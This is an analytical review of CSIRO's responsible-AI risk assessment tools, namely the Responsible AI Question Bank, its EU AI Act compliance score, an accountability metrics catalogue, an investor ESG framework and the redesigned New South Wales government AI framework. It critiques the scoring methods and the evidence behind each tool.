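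*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) replaces self-description with engineering evidence, such as configuration files and vulnerability scans. An assessor scores each security control from 0 to 3, and fixed rules calculate how feasible each type of attack would be. The same scores always produce the same result, but people still have to assign them. The framework covers only deliberate attacks, so it wouldn't detect an unfair loan model.

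The CSIRO authors could reply that these tools belong inside a C2AIRA framework, as specific techniques for answering its questions. They asked for objective tools in 2023 and share the concern about superficial answers. In an opinion article, Zhu writes that putting responsible AI into practice is "neither a box-ticking exercise nor a one-off initiative".

This is a good defence of keeping questionnaires. No scan of the bank's software could show whether a rejected applicant has someone to appeal to, or whether the bank should automate the decision at all. But for risks that a team can test, such as the privacy leak, the quality of the assessment depends mostly on the test, which C2AIRA leaves to others.

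## How CSIRO turned the ideas into assessment tools

CSIRO's Responsible AI Question Bank is the tool that builds most clearly on the C2AIRA review. The paper presenting it, which Xing did not co-write, treats the review as the first of five phases in its own project, which ran from 2022 to 2024. It cites the review for the gap the project was meant to fill, the lack of a comprehensive set of risk questions linked to one another and to existing standards.

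### The Question Bank

The team drew its first questions from five of the 16 frameworks: those from NIST, the European Commission's group, Canada, New South Wales and Microsoft. It wanted internationally recognized frameworks that contained risk questions and represented different regions and a leading company. Lee and colleagues extracted 382 questions and merged those on similar topics, which left 293. They released these in 2023 as QB4AIRA.

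The 2024 version has only 245 questions, even though the team had added 32 new ones. Ten of these came from the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, and 22 from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The revision must therefore have removed or merged at least 80 of the earlier questions. It also changed the balance between the principles:

| Principle | Questions in 2023 | Questions in 2024 |
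|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 71 | 14 |
| Human-centred values | 19 | 17 |
| Fairness | 38 | 32 |
| Privacy and security | 46 | 47 |
| Reliability and safety | 49 | 42 |
| Transparency and explainability | 30 | 32 |
| Contestability | 4 | 4 |
| Accountability | 36 | 57 |

The accountability category grew because all 22 questions from the ISO standard went into it. The question bank now has about four times as many questions about accountability as about wellbeing. Some of the old wellbeing questions may have moved to other categories, since CSIRO also revised the categories.

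Contestability still has only four questions. Lee and colleagues found a few questions on it in the Canadian and New South Wales frameworks, although the C2AIRA review had not counted either framework as covering it. They concluded that the other frameworks tend to deal with it implicitly under transparency or fairness. This also suggests that the review's count depended on labels.

Level 1 questions are for executives, level 2 for managers and level 3 for developers. On explainability, executives say whether all users can understand the outcome. Managers say whether the team designed the system "with interpretability in mind from the start", and developers say whether they looked into using the simplest and most interpretable model possible. Together, the answers at a lower level give a rough measure for the question above them.

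This is the Question Bank's version of connectedness, but it is incomplete. The executives' question is about a result, while the other two are about effort. A bank's developers could choose the simplest model available and still send rejected applicants an explanation they can't follow. Someone would have to show the explanations to applicants to find out whether they understand them. The C2AIRA study calls for specific techniques like this beneath the high-level questions, but the three questions in the example don't include one.

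Nobody is likely to ask all 245 questions, so the 2023 version included a decision tree for choosing among them. The assessor picks a principle, goes to its first category and asks the level 1 question, then either continues to the more detailed questions in that category or moves on to the next category. This saves time, but an assessor who moves on too early will miss questions that might have exposed a problem.

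According to CSIRO's *Question Bank for Safe and Responsible AI Risk Assessment* page, the question bank also has an interactive version that lets users filter the questions by lifecycle phase, risk category or evaluation method.

### The trial on eight research projects

The team tried the questions on eight early-stage AI projects at an Australian national research organisation, in fields such as food, health and energy. In January and February 2023, an assessor interviewed up to four people from each project for an hour and a half, asking three to five questions per principle, or 24 to 40 in total. A second round a few months later examined the risks in more depth, mostly with level 3 questions.

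The interviews brought up issues that people had missed. The leader of a drug discovery project, for example, hadn't considered who would own the intellectual property under agreements with outside universities, whose repositories held chemical formulas. Across the eight projects, accountability had the most medium and high risks, mainly because teams hadn't documented who was responsible for what and couldn't properly trace their work. Transparency was also a significant problem.

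Contestability came out as low risk. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of good practice, but early research projects may have involved few decisions that anyone would want to challenge.

Participants mainly complained that there were sometimes too many questions for the depth of assessment they needed, and that some questions didn't suit their project's stage. For example, a team that has barely started training a model can't say much about its accuracy. In response, the researchers assigned each question to a stage of the lifecycle, from planning to operation. The C2AIRA paper had already included this requirement, but the first version left it out.

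Lee and colleagues conclude that the bank is effective and feasible. The trial is better evidence of feasibility than of effectiveness, because it had no comparison group and an experienced assessor might have found the same risks without the bank. The projects also had flat hierarchies, and their leaders could answer questions at all three levels. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true of commercial projects, where people often know only their own part of the work.

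### The compliance score

The 2024 paper also shows how a company could use the bank to check a high-risk AI system against the EU AI Act. The authors identified 21 legal requirements for such systems and matched them to questions in the bank. The company answers 21 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". A "yes" earns one point and a "no" earns none, so the score is

S = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q₂₁

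where each Q is 1 or 0. (The printed formula adds up only ten questions. This must be a slip, because full compliance requires 21 points.) A score of 21 means full compliance. The company chooses a threshold, T, and any score from T to 20 counts as partial compliance. Anything lower is non-compliant.

Suppose a bank sets T at 15 and assesses its loan-scoring model:

| The bank's answers | Score | Result |
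|---|---|---|
| 21 "yes" | 21 | Full compliance |
| 20 "yes", but staff can't override the model | 20 | Partial compliance |
| 20 "yes", but the bank hasn't registered the model in the EU database | 20 | Partial compliance |
| 20 "yes" and one "not applicable" | 20 | Partial compliance |

Because every question has the same weight, the second and third banks get the same result, although one has a model nobody can overrule and the other has some paperwork to finish. The fourth bank has done nothing wrong, but it can't reach full compliance because the question that doesn't apply earns no point. The paper describes "not applicable" as an exemption from scoring, which is inconsistent with a fixed target of 21.

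The threshold, T, is also a problem, because a company that set it at 1 could fail 20 of the 21 questions and still call itself partially compliant.

The scoring would be easy to improve. The assessor could treat the most serious requirements as pass or fail and divide the remaining points by the number of questions that apply. The fourth bank would then score 20 out of 20. But this would give companies a reason to answer "not applicable" to awkward questions, so they would need to justify each exemption. Lee and colleagues say users can adjust the scoring, which they present as a simple illustration. The assessment could work as a to-do list for a compliance team, but the total is a poor guide to how safe or lawful a system is.

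The paper also applies the question bank to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as buying things with the owner's credit card. It lists 13 questions for them, arranged around safety components from a 2023 agent design that Xing co-wrote. One component is a "black box recorder", which logs what the agent does. Eleven of the questions come from the existing frameworks. The other two, which have no listed source, concern whether developers register the outside tools and models an agent uses and whether the agent checks where these came from. The researchers added these two to fill a gap in the frameworks.

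### Metrics for accountability

Yes/no questions are quick to answer, but Lee and colleagues accept that they can encourage a "checkbox mentality" and want answers to come with evidence. In 2023, the developers of a prototype CSIRO chatbot for risk assessment tried to use questions from the bank and found that it had no concrete metrics for measuring the risks. Lee and colleagues promised to add metrics and scoring methods to reduce subjective decisions, which the C2AIRA review had criticised in existing frameworks.

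Xing contributed to this part of the work. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, reviewed 40 academic studies and 24 other documents to find ways of measuring accountability. Xing was the last of the six authors. The catalogue has 11 process metrics, which cover what an organisation should do:

- **Responsibility:** define roles, set up a governance committee, decide how much risk is acceptable, train staff and assess their competence.
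- **Auditability:** record the history of the data, the model and the whole system, and carry out audits.
- **Redressability:** handle incidents and build in backup components.

The catalogue pairs these with resource metrics, which are the laws, guidelines and tools that help people do the work, and product metrics, which are the documents or system features that result from it. For an audit, a resource might be a published auditing guide, and the product would be the audit report.

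The product metrics are the most useful answer to the subjectivity problem. If a manager claims that the company trains its staff in responsible AI, an assessor knows to ask for the certificates. Two assessors should agree on whether the certificates exist, even if they disagree about how responsible the company is.

They could still disagree about whether the training was good. Xia and colleagues recognise that trained staff may not be competent, so they have a separate metric for competence. But they acknowledge that their metrics are mainly yes/no for now, with qualitative points to consider alongside. Many of the "metrics" are therefore closer to a list of evidence than to measurements. The catalogue also covers only one of the eight principles, although they intended it as the start of a larger collection.

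Xing also co-authored *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024). This short paper defines terms that AI researchers, software engineers and policymakers use differently, such as "testing" and "risk assessment". It then classifies evaluations of models and of whole systems, and maps them to stages of development and to groups such as producers, deployers and users. The distinction between models and systems matters because, for example, a self-driving car whose model recognises objects well still can't park safely if it steers badly. The paper is useful background for a C2AIRA framework, but it leaves the integrated evaluation method to future work.

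### The investor framework

CSIRO also adapted the Question Bank for investors, in a project with the Australian fund manager Alphinity. Many investors already judge companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues, and the project added responsible AI to that process. In *Integrating ESG and AI*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) describe interviews with 28 companies in eight sectors. About a third of the companies they invited declined, some because they had done little with AI and others because the subject was commercially sensitive. The sample therefore probably makes companies look better prepared than they are. Even so, only 40% of those interviewed had an internal policy on responsible AI, and 10% had published one.

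The framework has three steps. Investors first look at 27 common uses of AI across nine sectors to find the biggest risks and opportunities. Next, they check a company against ten governance indicators, such as whether at least one director has strong experience with technology. The last step is a "deep dive" of 42 questions, which come mainly from the Question Bank and cover all eight principles.

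Investors score each of the 42 answers from 0 to 5 and average the scores for each principle. An average of at least 4.5 is "strong", at least 3 is "moderate", at least 1.5 is "weak", and anything lower is "unacceptable". Investors can overrule the result.

The scale is more informative than yes or no, but it mostly measures disclosure. A company gets 0 if it provides no evidence and 5 if it discloses everything investors need. A company with careful but secret testing could therefore score lower than one with weaker testing and a good report. That may suit investors, who want companies to publish more, but it isn't the same as assessing risk. Averaging also hides failures, as in the compliance score. Three answers worth 5 and one worth 0 average 3.75, which counts as "moderate".

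CSIRO (2024) announced the framework on 29 April 2024. The Question Bank paper gives the date as April 2023, which can't be right because the interviews with companies only began that month. In the first week, more than 1,000 people downloaded the report and around 100 downloaded the toolkit. These figures show interest, but they don't measure how many investors used the framework or whether it changed their decisions. Alphinity said at the launch that it was already using the framework, and the researchers planned to survey people who had downloaded it.

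### The redesigned New South Wales framework

The most ambitious of these tools is the New South Wales government's AI framework, which the state redesigned with help from CSIRO's Data61. An earlier version was one of the 16 frameworks in the C2AIRA review. Pollock (2026), in *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies*, reported the launch on 27 January 2026. NSW Government's own announcement, *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, mentions a guide to AI agents from October 2025, so the launch came between October and late January. An earlier update, described in NSW Government's *New AI Framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*, sent higher-risk projects costing over $5 million to an expert committee.

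The old version could take 40 hours or more and relied on agencies to judge their own level of risk, a state official said in an interview in the NSW Government's *AI for public servants*. The new one starts with 16 questions and works out the risk level automatically. It takes 15 minutes according to the official, or under 30 according to the announcement. Both figures presumably cover only the opening questions, since higher-risk projects go on to a more detailed assessment.

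CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI* explains the method. It separates two kinds of risk:

- **Intrinsic risks** exist whether an AI system, ordinary software or a person does the job. They depend on the purpose, on whether the harm is reversible and on who could be affected.
- **Design risks** come from choices about the system, such as how much it does without human involvement, what data it uses and whether people can have mistakes corrected.

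If a housing agency ranks applicants, for example, a mistake could leave a family without a home. That risk is intrinsic, and no software can remove it. Whether an official checks the ranking, however, is a design choice. Separating intrinsic risks from design choices lets housing experts decide whether to automate the ranking at all, while engineers work on making it safer.

CSIRO calls this separation one of its key contributions but credits the state with the underlying idea and the overall design. Data61 tested the logic, refined it and calibrated the scoring.

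The framework then combines four layers of checks. The intrinsic-risk and pattern-matching layers check for dangerous features and combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress. A safety-net layer checks for high risks that the first two did not catch. A scoring layer adds up points and compares the result with the earlier ones, since a mismatch can reveal an unusual case.

This deals with the main fault of the Question Bank's compliance score, because a serious problem can put a system in the high-risk group even if its total is low. But all four layers use the same answers, so a wrong answer can cause errors in all of them.

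The 16 opening questions determine which of 349 "focus questions" the assessor sees. The tool links the answers to risks, suggested treatments and legal requirements. It also has a list of 32 critical uses, such as health diagnosis. A public chatbot that helps people apply for government services counts as high risk because it could collect personal information and influence the advice they receive. The agency must then arrange privacy, cybersecurity and legal reviews and submit the project to an independent committee.

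Data61 focused its questions on the conditions that create risk, rather than on whether a team had used a particular safeguard, and left the tool to recommend safeguards afterwards. Questions in the Question Bank, by contrast, are often about whether a team has set up a particular mechanism. The new approach makes it harder to tick a box for a safeguard that doesn't work, and the questions should need fewer changes as safeguards improve. The separation isn't complete, though, because one of the design factors is whether there is a way to seek redress, which is itself a safeguard.

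Much of the New South Wales framework resembles C2AIRA. The questions adapt to earlier answers, risks lead to mitigations, and the tool identifies who needs to be involved. Its intrinsic and design risks also somewhat resemble the review's hazards and vulnerabilities. But CSIRO doesn't mention the 2023 study in its account of the framework, and the state names the EU AI Act and Australia's national framework for AI in government as its models. The Question Bank and the investor framework have documented links to C2AIRA, while the New South Wales framework is connected to it only by these similarities and CSIRO's involvement in both.

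CSIRO tested the logic on more than 2,400 AI use cases, compared with eight projects for the Question Bank, and found that it consistently identified high-risk ones. However, CSIRO describes only 20 of the cases as reference cases with known risk levels. It also gives no error rates, so an agency can't tell how often the tool rates a dangerous system as low risk or sends a harmless one for review.

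Even with a perfect result on the 20 reference cases, the true error rate could be as high as 14% if the cases were a random sample (at 95% confidence, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). The researchers instead picked them from real government projects, examples in the EU AI Act and known incidents. Such cases may be easier to classify than the ambiguous ones that agencies bring.

Agencies could provide better evidence by running their existing systems through the new tool and comparing the results with expert reviews. That may not happen soon, because systems already in use won't need a new assessment unless their scope, risk or features have changed greatly, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*.
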